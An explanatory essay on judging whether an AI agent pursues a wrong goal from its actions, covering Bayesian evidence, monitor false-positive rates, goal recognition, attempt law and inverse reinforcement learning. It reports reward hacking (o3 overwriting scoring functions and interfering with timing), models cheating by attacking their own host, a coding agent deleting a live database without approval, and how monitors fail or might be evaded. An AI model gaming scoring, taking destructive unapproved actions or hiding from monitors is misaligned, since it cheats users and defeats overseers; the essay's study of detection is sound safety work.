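Many of an agent's actions can have the same explanation, just as many deaths at a medical practice can be explained by its patients being frail. For example, companies regularly rotate their credentials, which means replacing old passwords and keys with new ones. An agent given that task opens one credentials file after another, and the task explains all of those reads.

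Suppose that one honest run in 100 is a rotation task, and that agents on such tasks open sensitive files at 30% of their steps, exactly as misaligned agents do. The average over all honest runs can still be 10%, so the average gives no hint of a problem. Whatever pattern of reads the observer sees, a rotation task would produce it as often as a misaligned run would. Since an honest run has a 1 in 100 chance of being a rotation task, the pattern is at least a hundredth as probable in an honest run as in a misaligned one:

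$$\frac{P(\text{pattern}\mid M)}{P(\text{pattern}\mid H)} \;\le\; \frac{P(\text{pattern}\mid M)}{0.01 \times P(\text{pattern}\mid M)} = 100$$

A ratio of 100 brings the probability of misalignment to about 1%, and further reads can't raise it. An observer who kept multiplying by 3 would wrongly expect to reach 90% after about 74 steps. About 100 rotation runs would cross the limit for every misaligned run. The reads alone could make the observer 90% sure only if fewer than one in 90,000 honest runs were rotation tasks.

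The correct calculation for a whole trajectory uses ratios that take the earlier actions into account:

$$\frac{P(a_1,\dots,a_n\mid M)}{P(a_1,\dots,a_n\mid H)} \;=\; \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{P(a_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},M)}{P(a_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},H)}$$

If a run is honest and has had a dozen reads in a row, it is almost certainly a rotation task. Another read is then about as likely in an honest run with that history as in a misaligned one, so its ratio is close to 1. An observer who knows the agent's task can judge reads more accurately from the start. Reads during a rotation task are no evidence of misalignment, but a single read by an agent asked to correct the spelling on a web page might have a ratio far above 3.

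Earlier actions can also make a later one stronger evidence. Suppose 20% of honest runs copy a database and 20% give a new account access to storage, but only 1% do both because the steps belong to different jobs. Suppose also that half of all thefts include both steps and the other half include neither. Each step alone is 2.5 times as likely in a theft as in an honest run, and multiplying the two ratios gives 6.25. But the pair is actually 50 times as likely in a theft (0.5/0.01). An observer who judges the steps separately therefore misses most of the evidence, which comes from both steps appearing in the same run.

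Mistakes about the rates add up in the same way as the evidence does. If an agent opens sensitive files at 22 of its 74 steps, rates of 30% for misaligned runs and 10% for honest ones give a combined ratio of about 66,000. If the honest rate is really 15%, the ratio is only about 170. An error of five percentage points, repeated at every step, makes weak evidence look like near-proof. The honest rate is fairly easy to measure because there are so many honest runs, but the misaligned rate is much harder. With one misaligned run in 10,000, a researcher would have to search about a million runs to find a hundred examples, and would need some other way of recognising them.

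### Rare cases and false alarms

Many monitors either flag a run or leave it alone, and Bayes' rule applies to these flags too. A monitor's *detection rate* is the share of bad cases it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent cases it flags. The likelihood ratio of a flag is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate.

A monitor that flags 90% of misaligned runs and only 1% of honest ones sounds good, and its flags have a ratio of 90. But in 10,000 runs it will flag about 100 honest runs and, nine times in ten, the one misaligned run. The share of its flags that are true is

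$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.0001}{0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.009$$

or less than 1%. The monitor is wrong about only one honest run in 100, yet it is wrong about more than 99 flags in 100, because honest runs are so much more common.

Axelsson makes this argument about systems that detect break-ins to computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He introduces it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, both for people who have a disease and for people who don't. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess much higher because they overlook how rare the disease is.

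Axelsson then imagines a small office network that produces a million log records a day. Two break-ins occur each day and affect ten records each, so two records in every 100,000 belong to a break-in. If a detector flags all of these records and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of the break-in records, the share falls to 58%. If it still catches all of them but its false-positive rate rises to one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real. Axelsson concludes that the false-positive rate limits such systems much more than their ability to recognise an attack does. Axelsson also suggests, based on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships, that most operators would lose faith in an alarm well before it was wrong half the time.

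In the AI agent example, a monitor with a 90% detection rate would need a false-positive rate of about 9 in 100,000 for half of its flags to be true. A monitor that falls short of this can still be useful if it reduces 10,000 runs to about 101 for review. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all takes about 17 hours, with a 90% chance that the misaligned run is among them. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage the run might do and whether a review can determine that it is misaligned. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a dilemma for companies, in which acting on every signal is expensive when hackers are rare, but a detector is useless if everyone ignores it.

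Almost all runs that the monitor does not flag are honest, but this offers little reassurance because almost all runs are honest anyway. A monitor that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% of runs correctly.

These figures all depend on an assumed base rate of one in 10,000. If one run in 100 were misaligned, nearly half of the same monitor's flags would be correct. AI agents may also differ from burglars and hackers because many runs can use copies of one model. If a model acquired a wrong goal in training, every copy might have it, and an observer could combine evidence from thousands of runs. But the copies may share innocent habits too, such as opening more files than the task requires, so the observer would again risk treating one habit as thousands of independent pieces of evidence.

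Action-level monitoring has a further problem, because a long run gives it many chances to raise a false alarm. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of honest actions, and does so independently, the chance that an honest run of 100 steps contains at least one flag is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

So the monitor flags about 63% of honest runs. Even if it never missed a misaligned run, a flagged run would have only about a 1 in 6,300 chance of being misaligned, not much higher than the 1 in 10,000 the observer started with. To keep false alarms to 1% of honest runs, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one action in 10,000.

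As with the reads, much depends on whether the false alarms are independent. If all of them came from the rotation tasks, the monitor would flag only 1% of honest runs, but it would flag those runs at every step, so they would look very bad.

An observer can reduce the problem by counting flags instead of reacting to the first. Suppose the monitor flags 5% of actions in misaligned runs and 1% in honest ones, again independently. Over 100 steps, nearly all misaligned runs contain at least one flag, but so do 63% of honest ones, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.6. Five or more flags occur in 56% of misaligned runs and 0.34% of honest ones, a ratio of about 160. Requiring five flags therefore raises the likelihood ratio about a hundredfold without any improvement in how well the monitor judges single actions, though it misses more misaligned runs.

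### Working out a goal from a route

The probabilities so far have been assumptions. Researchers in goal recognition, a branch of AI and psychology, calculate them by asking what a sensible agent would do if it had each of several goals. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, treat this as planning in reverse. Their model assumes that agents usually take cheap routes to their goals but sometimes make poor choices:

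$$P(\text{move}\mid \text{goal}) \;\propto\; e^{\beta V}$$

Here $V$ is the value of a move, which is higher when the agent needs less effort to reach the goal that way, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks the best move. Bayes' rule then converts the probabilities of the moves into probabilities of the goals.

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason like this by showing 16 participants 99 short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze. The dot represented an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked places, A, B or C. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

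In some animations, a solid wall stood in the dot's way, and the shortest routes to A and B both went around it. Participants rated A and B about equally until the dot had passed the wall, when one step towards either of them showed which one it was heading for. In other animations, the wall had a gap that would have let the dot go straight to B. The dot still went around the wall, and participants rated B much lower, since an agent heading for B would have used the gap. The same steps were therefore better evidence of the dot's goal when the wall had a gap.

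The best version of the model, which allows the agent to change its goal along the way, had a correlation of 0.97 with the participants' ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. A version with one fixed goal reached 0.82. But a much simpler rule, which uses only the latest move and favours whichever goal the dot just moved towards, reached 0.96.

That result challenges the view that an observer always needs the whole trajectory. It arose because the latest move and the whole route usually pointed to the same goal. The exceptions were animations where the latest move fit A and B equally well but the earlier route did not. When the dot had gone around the wall despite the gap, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the simple rule gave them about the same rating. Ignoring the history therefore makes little difference when the latest action is revealing, and much more when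 it is ambiguous.

These correlations measure how well the model predicts people's guesses, not how often the guesses are right. The participants could also see all the possible goals, marked with letters, whereas someone watching a real agent may not have thought of its actual goal.

In a maze, a program can calculate the value of every move from every square. That becomes impractical in larger problems. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, published in 2010, offer a method that needs only an ordinary planning program, which finds a cheap sequence of actions that reaches a given goal. For each possible goal $G$, the program finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions $O$ and the cheapest plan that does not. If their costs are $c(G,O)$ and $c(G,\bar{O})$, then

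$$\frac{P(O\mid G)}{P(\bar{O}\mid G)} = e^{-\beta\,[c(G,O)-c(G,\bar{O})]}$$

Ramírez and Geffner give the example of an agent that can move up, down, left or right on a grid, and whose first move is up. One possible goal is directly above it, and two others are above it to the left and to the right. Moving up is on a shortest route to all three, but it is still evidence for the middle goal, because only that goal's shortest route requires it. An agent heading for the middle goal would add two steps by starting in any other direction, while an agent heading for either of the others could just as well have started sideways. With $\beta = 1$ and equal starting probabilities, the middle goal has a probability of 47% after the move, and the others have 27% each.

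They tested the method on several kinds of planning problem. In Block Words, an agent stacks six lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. In the intrusion problems, a hacker works towards one of 15 goals, each a different combination of break-ins, data thefts and vandalism on various servers. The program received a sample of actions from anywhere in a complete plan and identified the most likely goals. The table gives the average number of goals that tied as most likely.

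| Share of actions seen | Block Words (20 goals) | Intrusion (15 goals) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 1.8 |
| 30% | 3.25 | 1.13 |
| 50% | 2.23 | 1 |
| 70% | 1.27 | 1 |
| 100% | 1.13 | 1 |

The true goal was always ranked first or tied for first. In the Block Words problems, observing 10% of a plan meant seeing only about one action, which left six words equally likely. In the intrusion problems, one or two actions were nearly enough to identify the goal, probably because each action there concerns a particular server. All 15 goals in the intrusion problems belong to a hacker, so the experiment shows that the method can distinguish one attack from another. It does not test whether the method can distinguish an attack from an administrator's ordinary work, which may need many of the same steps.

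Other methods look for landmarks, which are conditions that every plan for a goal has to satisfy at some point. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, give an example with blocks that can spell RED, BED or SAD. The agent's first four moves put E on top of D, which both RED and BED require. It then picks up R and places it on E. The goal is easy to infer from the whole plan, but Pereira and colleagues point out that it is much less obvious without the last move. One of their methods therefore gives more weight to landmarks that fewer goals share.

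*The More the Merrier?!* (Gusmao, Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2020) measured how landmark methods improve as they are given more of a plan. With one version, the correct goal was among the answers 63.4% of the time when the program was given 10% of the actions, 89.9% with half of them, and 99.6% with all of them. Using more landmarks did not always help, and the researchers concluded that it generally matters more how informative the landmarks are than how many there are.

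### How many steps two goals can share

Ambiguity in an agent's early steps matters a great deal if the agent might do something irreversible halfway through the task, but it may not matter much if the observer can wait until the end. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) introduced a measure called *worst-case distinctiveness*, the largest number of steps an agent can take along a best route to its goal before the observer can be sure which goal it is. This is the length of the longest sequence of steps that begins a best route to each of two different goals.

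Consider a grid with a start at (0, 0) and possible goals at (−3, 6) and (3, 6). An agent can move one square up, down, left or right. A shortest route to either goal has nine steps, six up and three sideways, in any order. The sideways steps go left for one goal and right for the other, so shortest routes to the two goals can share only the six upward steps, and the worst-case distinctiveness is 6. An agent that goes straight up to (0, 6) has completed two-thirds of its journey, and the observer has learned nothing about which goal it has. By symmetry, each upward step has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so the product of all six is also 1.

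Suppose the square (0, 1), just above the start, is now blocked. The agent has to step sideways first, and if it is following a shortest route, that step reveals its goal. The worst-case distinctiveness falls from 6 to 0. Neither route becomes longer, because an agent heading for (3, 6) can go right one square, up six, and then right two more. Keren and colleagues use a similar example of an airport hall with gates for domestic and international flights, where a single barrier reduces the measure from 4 to 0 without making anyone walk farther.

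How ambiguous an agent's actions are depends partly on how the task is set up. In the backup story, the company could give the nightly job its own key that opens nothing else. An agent repairing the backup would then have no need to open the general credentials file, so opening it would be much stronger evidence of another goal. Such a change is not always possible. Keren and colleagues searched four families of planning problems for actions they could remove without making any goal harder to reach. They found removals that reduced ambiguity in 47% of the problems in one family but only 9% in another.

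The measure describes the worst case, but a typical agent may reveal its goal much sooner. On the open grid, an agent that picks at random among the 84 shortest routes to its goal takes an average of only 1.5 upward steps before its first sideways one. The worst case matters most for an agent that has a reason to prefer steps an aligned agent would also take.

The measure also assumes that agents never waste a step, that actions always have the expected result, and that the observer sees everything. The first assumption matters a great deal in the grid. If agents may take up to two unnecessary steps, the longest beginning that the two goals can share is eight steps, with or without the blocked square, so the barrier that gave the goal away immediately no longer improves the worst case. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren) extends the measure to agents that depart from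 the best route, deliberately or naively. *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (Kasumba, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses models of how people really behave, including models trained on human choices. Its experiments with human participants confirmed that redesigning an environment in this way can make people's goals easier to recognise.

With imperfect agents, a sideways step is strong evidence but no longer proof. In the model of Baker and colleagues, a step to the right on the open grid is $e^{2\beta}$ times as likely from an agent heading for the right-hand goal as from one heading for the left-hand goal, because it brings the first agent a step closer to its goal and takes the second a step further away. With $\beta = 2$, the ratio is about 55 for one step and about 160,000 for three, more than the 90,000 that took 74 steps in the example with sensitive files.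 Evidence about a goal can therefore stay at zero for most of a trajectory and then build up within two or three actions. But the warning about shared explanations still applies. If something has blocked the passage on the left, an agent heading for the left-hand goal might take all three steps to get around it.

### Actions that make a goal clear

An agent can also choose its actions to help an observer. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, distinguish predictable motion, which an observer who already knows the goal would expect, from legible motion, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly and confidently. If a robot reaches straight for a green object with a red one beside it, the movement is predictable, but for a while the hand could be aimed at either object. Swinging the hand out to the side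 away from the red object is less efficient and less expected, but it makes the goal clear much earlier.

To plan a legible movement, Dragan and Srinivasa use the same kind of reasoning as Baker and colleagues. The robot estimates how probable each goal would seem to someone who had watched the movement so far, and adjusts its path to make the right one seem more probable. But in their user studies, a path that strayed too far from the expected one confused people and made them less confident about what the robot was doing.

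The robot in these experiments acts so that its partner can understand it, and an observer can't count on a misaligned agent to do the same. Legible behaviour by honest agents would still help, because it would change the denominator of the likelihood ratio. If honest agents avoided every read that the task did not clearly require, they might open sensitive files at only 1% of their steps instead of 10%. If misaligned agents still did so at 30%, a single read would have a likelihood ratio of 30, and the observer would need about 15 independent steps, instead of 74, to become 90% sure.

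## Which single actions do reveal a purpose

Some actions are much better evidence of a goal than opening a file, and a few are nearly conclusive on their own. In 1965 the psychologists Edward E. Jones and Keith E. Davis proposed a theory of what such actions have in common. It describes how people infer what someone wants or is like from what that person does. Jones and Harris (1967) call such an inference "correspondent" to the extent that the same description fits both the behaviour and the trait behind it, as when we conclude from a generous act that the person is generous.

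According to the theory, an observer compares the effects of the chosen action with the effects of the alternatives. Only *noncommon effects*, which one option has and the others lack, can explain the choice. JoVE, a publisher of teaching videos, gives the example of someone who cancels a holiday to volunteer at a shelter, which suggests that the person puts helping others ahead of enjoyment. An action also reveals more if few people would want its effects or if it breaks a norm. Openly disagreeing with a group reveals more than going along with it, since people go along for many reasons.

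Suppose the backup agent can copy the customer database either to the backup server named in its instructions or to an outside address that is not on any company list.

| Effect | Named backup server | Unlisted outside address |
|---|---|---|
| A second copy exists | Yes | Yes |
| The agent learns whether copying works | Yes | Yes |
| The nightly job can find the copy | Yes | No |
| Someone outside the company can read the records | No | Yes |

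An observer learns almost nothing when an agent picks the named server, because nearly any agent would do so. Picking the outside address is stronger evidence, because the agent gives up an effect that a repairer needs and gains one that hardly any honest agent wants. If misaligned agents use such an address in 20% of runs and honest agents do so in 0.1%, the likelihood ratio is 200, compared with 3 for opening a sensitive file. But if one run in 10,000 is misaligned, a ratio of 200 raises the probability of misalignment to only about 2%.

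An honest agent might send customer records to an unlisted address because the named server is full, or because the address belongs to a contractor whom nobody added to the list. The observer therefore has to know which alternatives the agent had. If the named server is full, a successful copy is another noncommon effect of using the outside address. The more effects differ between two options, the harder it is to tell which effect the agent wanted.

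If the engineer had told the agent to use the outside address, using it would hardly have been the agent's choice. People tend to credit others with attitudes that match their behaviour even when the situation left them little choice. Most researchers regard this as an error. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) reply that it seems like an error only if one assumes that situations and dispositions determine behaviour completely. If some people resist pressure, giving way to it is still slight evidence of a person's disposition. Suppose every thief would follow the engineer's instruction, while 90% of honest agents would follow it and the rest would stop to ask. Following it then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 in favour of the agent being a thief.

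### Criminal intent on the face of an act

New Zealand's courts once required an action to reveal its purpose before convicting anyone of an attempted crime. The law of attempts does not punish people for merely intending a crime or preparing for one, so courts need some way to tell preparation from an attempt.

In a 1902 textbook, John Salmond proposed a test for whether acts reveal a criminal purpose, which lawyers call the equivocality test. He applied it as a judge in *R v Barker* (1924), and *Proximity in Criminal Attempts*, a note in a Wellington law review, traces the test's later history. To count as an attempt, the acts had to be enough on their own to "declare and proclaim the guilty purpose". If an act looked innocent, no other evidence of its purpose could turn it into an attempt. The test resembles action-level monitoring without context.

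The results were odd. In *R v Moore* (1936), the court held that an elderly man's inviting a child into his hut was too remote from any crime because it could have been innocent, even though there was conclusive evidence that his intention was criminal. In *Campbell and Bradley v Ward* (1955), the court found a man not guilty of attempted theft, although he admitted climbing into someone else's car to steal its battery.

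Two accounts of that case give different reasons. The law review note explains that climbing into a car can have an innocent purpose. *Crossing the Line into Crime* (Jacobs, 2011), a dissertation on the law of attempts, explains that the act left it unclear which crime the man had in mind. Only the first kind of ambiguity leaves open whether someone has a wrong goal at all. A guard deciding whether to get the man out of the car doesn't need to know whether he wants the battery or the radio. Similarly, someone deciding whether to stop an AI agent often doesn't need to know which wrong goal it is pursuing.

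Salmond had meant his test to measure how close an act came to the crime. In 1928 the Court of Appeal added that the accused must also have "started out" to commit the offence. Judges then had to ask both how close the act was and whether it proved the intent by itself, a combination that the law review note calls absurd. In the Crimes Act 1961, Parliament removed the requirement that the act prove the intent by itself. Section 72 still requires an intent to commit the offence, but an act closely enough connected with the offence can now be an attempt "whether or not there was any act unequivocally showing the intent". Prosecutors can prove the intent by other means, such as a confession.

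### Knowing the purpose and choosing when to act

How clear a person's purpose is doesn't depend on how close they are to achieving it. According to the law review note, intent stays constant from the decision to commit a crime until its completion, while the physical acts bring the person closer to it. The man in the car had admitted his purpose, so the court had no doubt about it, even though his act was ambiguous. In the English case *R v Robinson* (1915), a jeweller faked a burglary to defraud his insurers. Faking a burglary has few innocent uses, so this act revealed a great deal about his purpose. The court still found no attempt, because he had not yet told the insurers about the supposed burglary.

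New Zealand's Court of Appeal returned to the problem in *R v Harpur* (2010). Harpur had described in messages a sexual offence he wanted to commit against a child, and police arrested him as he waited in his car at the agreed meeting place. Sitting in a parked car is an ordinary act, but the messages showed why he was there. The court preferred to consider his conduct "in the round", counting his acts together and reading them alongside the evidence of his intent.

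An earlier decision, *R v Wilcox* (1982), had refused to add separate acts of preparation together. Police had stopped men with loaded rifles a kilometre from the bank they were on their way to rob. The refusal is hard to defend as a rule about evidence of purpose, since steps like the backup agent's copying and its grant of access reveal far more together than separately. It is more reasonable as a rule about when to punish. Jacobs reports the objection that someone can make many preparations and still be far from committing a crime, while a single impulsive act can be very close to one.

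In *Harpur*, the court also allowed strong evidence of intent to make up for acts being further from the crime. Jacobs criticises the court for setting no limit on this, because someone whose purpose is obvious enough might then be guilty after doing almost nothing.

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for US states, takes a middle course by requiring a "substantial step" towards the crime that is "strongly corroborative" of the person's criminal purpose. The step has to support the other evidence of that purpose, whereas Salmond's test required it to prove the purpose by itself. One of the Code's examples is possessing materials that could serve no lawful purpose for that person in the circumstances. Such materials are revealing for the reason Jones and Davis gave, because their only effects are ones few people want.

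Courts wait partly because someone who is still preparing may have a change of heart, and because a conviction carries a stigma. Neither reason matters much when a company is deciding whether to pause an AI agent, since a pause usually only delays the work. A company can therefore reasonably step in on evidence far too weak for a conviction. But if wrong goals are rare, most of the agents it stops will have been pursuing the intended goal, and stopping them will not show what they were trying to do.

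### Agents that tamper with the scoring

Sometimes a single action is nearly enough to show an AI agent's purpose. Many of the clearest examples are of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in a test instead of solving the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test in which o3, an OpenAI model, had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program found the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated, returned it as its own, and interfered with the measurement of its running time. On another task, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success and submitted a trivial program.

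Solving the task and tampering with the scoring would both produce a high score, but only solving it gives the user a working program. An agent that tampers has therefore passed up the result the user wanted. Tampering is also hard to do by accident, because the agent has to write code whose only use is to fool the scoring system. METR paid people more for better scores on its tasks, yet it knew of only one case in which a person had done anything similar. People have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, but few seem to tamper with the scoring by mistake.

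The remaining innocent explanation is that o3 misunderstood what the user wanted. METR tested this by asking o3, after it had produced the plan for the fake graphics program, whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. It answered "no" all ten times. METR also ran one task 20 times with each of several instructions and recorded how often o3's first response included a plan to hack the scoring. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reprints the figures, which were 80% with the original instructions and 95% when METR told o3 to use only methods the designer likely intended. The rise is three runs out of 20 and may be chance. But if o3 had simply misunderstood, the clearer instruction should have made such plans much less frequent.

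The tampering shows that o3 put the score ahead of the program, but not why it pursued the score. METR suggests models may treat such tasks as a game in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge. In another version, METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, and o3 still hacked the scoring in 14 of 20 attempts. METR thought the scenario might have looked contrived to the model, so this result doesn't rule out the game explanation.

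How often a model exploits the scoring also depends on the setting. o3 hacked the scoring in 0.7% of runs on METR's HCAST tasks, but more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, another set of tasks, including in every run of one task. One possible explanation METR gives is that models could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which may have prompted them to think of exploiting it. When a model acts the same way in every run of a task, the action is evidence of how it behaves in that situation, but much weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

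Other cases are harder to classify. In a set of programming-contest tasks, agents often assumed that they had been given a file of answers and wrote code to read it, but no such file existed. METR counted this as reward hacking, but admitted that it was unclear whether trying to read nonexistent answers is cheating. In another task, models had to build a program from a short list of permitted operations, and many used forbidden ones. METR left this task out of its count because the models might have broken the rule to get a better score or might have forgotten it.

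How an observer classifies such actions can greatly change the conclusions. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a human. The estimate was about 11 hours if attempts to cheat counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure reliable.

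Sometimes an action is suspicious only because the task's rules forbid it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which models have to break into simulated computer systems to find a hidden sequence of characters. The models are supposed to attack the target system, but attacking the system they run on is cheating. An observer who sees only that a model attacked a computer can't tell whether it cheated. Every model that AISI examined for this behaviour attempted to cheat at least some of the time. By "cheating", AISI doesn't necessarily mean that a model intended to deceive, and some models described their actions as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

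Automatic monitors do well when an action's purpose is obvious. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming tasks, found that a language model acting as judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases. Ambiguous cases need reviewers who know the task. METR's early monitoring produced so many false positives that it used the results only to choose runs for manual review. To check its later monitors, METR (2025) had to build MALT, a collection of manually reviewed transcripts that also includes runs confirmed to be innocent.

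### The PocketOS deletion

The agent that deleted PocketOS's live database did far more damage than one that cheats on a test, but its action reveals much less about its purpose. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it deleted the storage volume that held the data after encountering a credential mismatch in the test version of the system. *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) describes how rental businesses temporarily lost access to their bookings and customer records.

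An action shows that someone wanted its effects only if they knew what those effects would be. Hardly anyone would want to destroy a company's live data, so an observer who applied the theory of Jones and Davis mechanically would infer hostility from the deletion. But when Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test version and had not checked (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). If the agent did believe this, it expected to remove a faulty test volume, which an honest repairer might well want to do.

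We shouldn't rely too heavily on that explanation, because the agent wrote it after Crane had confronted it, and a language model can produce a plausible account of its past actions whether or not the account is true. Farrant quotes another part of the reply, in which the agent called deleting a database volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible" and wrote that it should have asked first. Whatever it believed about the volume, it broke a rule against running destructive commands without the user's approval. The harm and the broken rule are clear, but we have to infer the agent's purpose.

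The circumstances are better evidence of a mistake. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database. The agent had found a valid access token, and Railway's system carried out the deletion request just as it would have for an engineer's script. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* adds that PocketOS had created the token for routine work on web domains and did not know that it could delete live data. According to Abdelwahab, the agent took deletion to be a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. Railway had an interest in calling the incident the agent's error, but Crane, who blamed the industry's weak safeguards, also described an attempt to fix the mismatch.

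The likelihood ratio depends on how often agents with each kind of goal take an action, not on how much damage the action does. Most wrong goals give an agent no reason to destroy a database. Suppose misaligned agents delete live data in one run in 1,000, and honest agents do so by mistake in one run in 100,000. The ratio is 100, but if one run in 10,000 is misaligned, about 99 of every 100 such deletions are mistakes.

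We also can't infer much about the purpose from the eventual harm. Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive speaking to Crane, according to both men. If the backups had really been lost, the damage would have been far worse, but the agent's reasons for sending the command would have been the same.

### When one action is enough

One action is enough to show a wrong goal when it has an effect that does not serve the intended goal, the agent knew about that effect and had another way to do its job, and honest agents almost never do the same thing. The last condition is hard to meet if misalignment is rare. If one run in 10,000 is misaligned, an observer needs a likelihood ratio of about 90,000 to be 90% sure. If 20% of misaligned agents copy the database to an unlisted outside address, that ratio requires honest agents to do so in no more than one run in 450,000. A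 company would struggle to measure a rate that low. If one run in 100 were misaligned, a ratio of about 900 would be enough, and honest agents could copy the database to such an address in up to one run in 4,500.

The observer also has to know what the agent knew, which a log of actions often doesn't show. Code that tampers with a scoring function partly avoids this difficulty, because it shows that its writer understood how the scoring worked. A short deletion command gives no such evidence. A single recorded action can therefore reveal much more if it is a long, specialised piece of code than if it is a command that agents use every day.

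Actions as plain as o3's also depend on the agent making little effort to hide them. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly overtly and that OpenAI detected and reported incidents, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more worrying tendencies. But METR would become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. An agent that takes no revealing actions may therefore be aligned, or it may be hiding its misbehavior.

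An action may reveal a purpose too late to prevent harm, because the effect that reveals the purpose is often the harm itself. Copying the records to an outside address shows what the thief wants because it puts them within someone else's reach, but by the time the observer sees the completed copy, the records have already left the company. The faked burglary was an exception, because it revealed the jeweller's plan before the insurers had paid anything.

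A company can sometimes create that kind of gap deliberately. Users of Railway's dashboard already had 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent in the PocketOS incident used a route that deleted the volume immediately. Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to that route. Someone who notices a deletion within that time can now reverse it without first working out whether the agent was careless or hostile.

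## Why a complete record of behaviour can still fit several goals

Watching an agent for longer can reveal its goal, as when three sideways steps on the open grid revealed a goal that six upward steps had hidden. But some differences between goals never show in an agent's behaviour, however long anyone watches. Suppose an agent repairs backups for a year and never meets anyone who wants to buy customer records. Its logs could be identical whether it would have sold the records or refused.

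*Identifiability* is whether unlimited observations of the available kind could single out one goal. If they could not, the observer needs a different kind of observation.

### From behaviour back to rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program receives rewards and learns a policy that collects as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy and tries to infer the reward function. Baker and colleagues similarly inferred where a dot was heading, but they had only three marked places to choose from. In inverse reinforcement learning, any way of assigning numbers to states is a possible goal.

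Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Let $R$ list the reward for each state, and let $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, be the discount factor, so that a reward one step later counts only $\gamma$ times as much. The matrix $P_\pi$ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state under the observed policy, and $P_a$ gives the same probabilities if the agent takes action $a$ instead. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action $a$,

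$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \;\ge\; 0$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is a list of values, one for each state, giving the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there onwards. Multiplying it by $P_\pi$ gives the average value of the state the agent moves to next, and multiplying it by $P_a$ gives the average value of the state it would reach by taking $a$. The condition therefore requires that the agent could never do better by switching to another action for one step.

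Consider a corridor of three squares, where an agent can step left, step right or stay. It always walks right until it reaches the third square, and then stays there. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the condition reduces to two inequalities:

$$R_3 \ge R_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1R_2 + 0.9R_3 \ge R_1$$

Rewards of 0, 0 and 1 satisfy both conditions and describe an agent that cares only about the third square. Rewards of 0.8, 0 and 1 also satisfy both, but describe an agent that likes the first square nearly as much as the third. Rewards of 0, 0 and 0 satisfy both too, and describe an agent that doesn't care where it is and happens to walk right. Watching the agent walk right another thousand times would not rule out any of these, because all three are consistent with it walking right every time.

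Several reward functions fit the observed behaviour, so Ng and Russell had to choose among them. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they wanted one that clearly separates good policies from bad ones. Their rule favours reward functions that make the alternatives to the observed actions look as bad as possible and that reward few states. The rule selects a reward function but adds no evidence about what the agent wants.

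### Units, means and untested differences

Some of this ambiguity doesn't matter. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The second list is the first with 1 subtracted from each number and the results divided by 3, which doesn't change how an agent acts. Constant rewards, such as the three zeros in the corridor, are a special case. They make every policy optimal, so no experiment can exclude them. Amin and Singh call both kinds of ambiguity *representational* and regard them as superficial.

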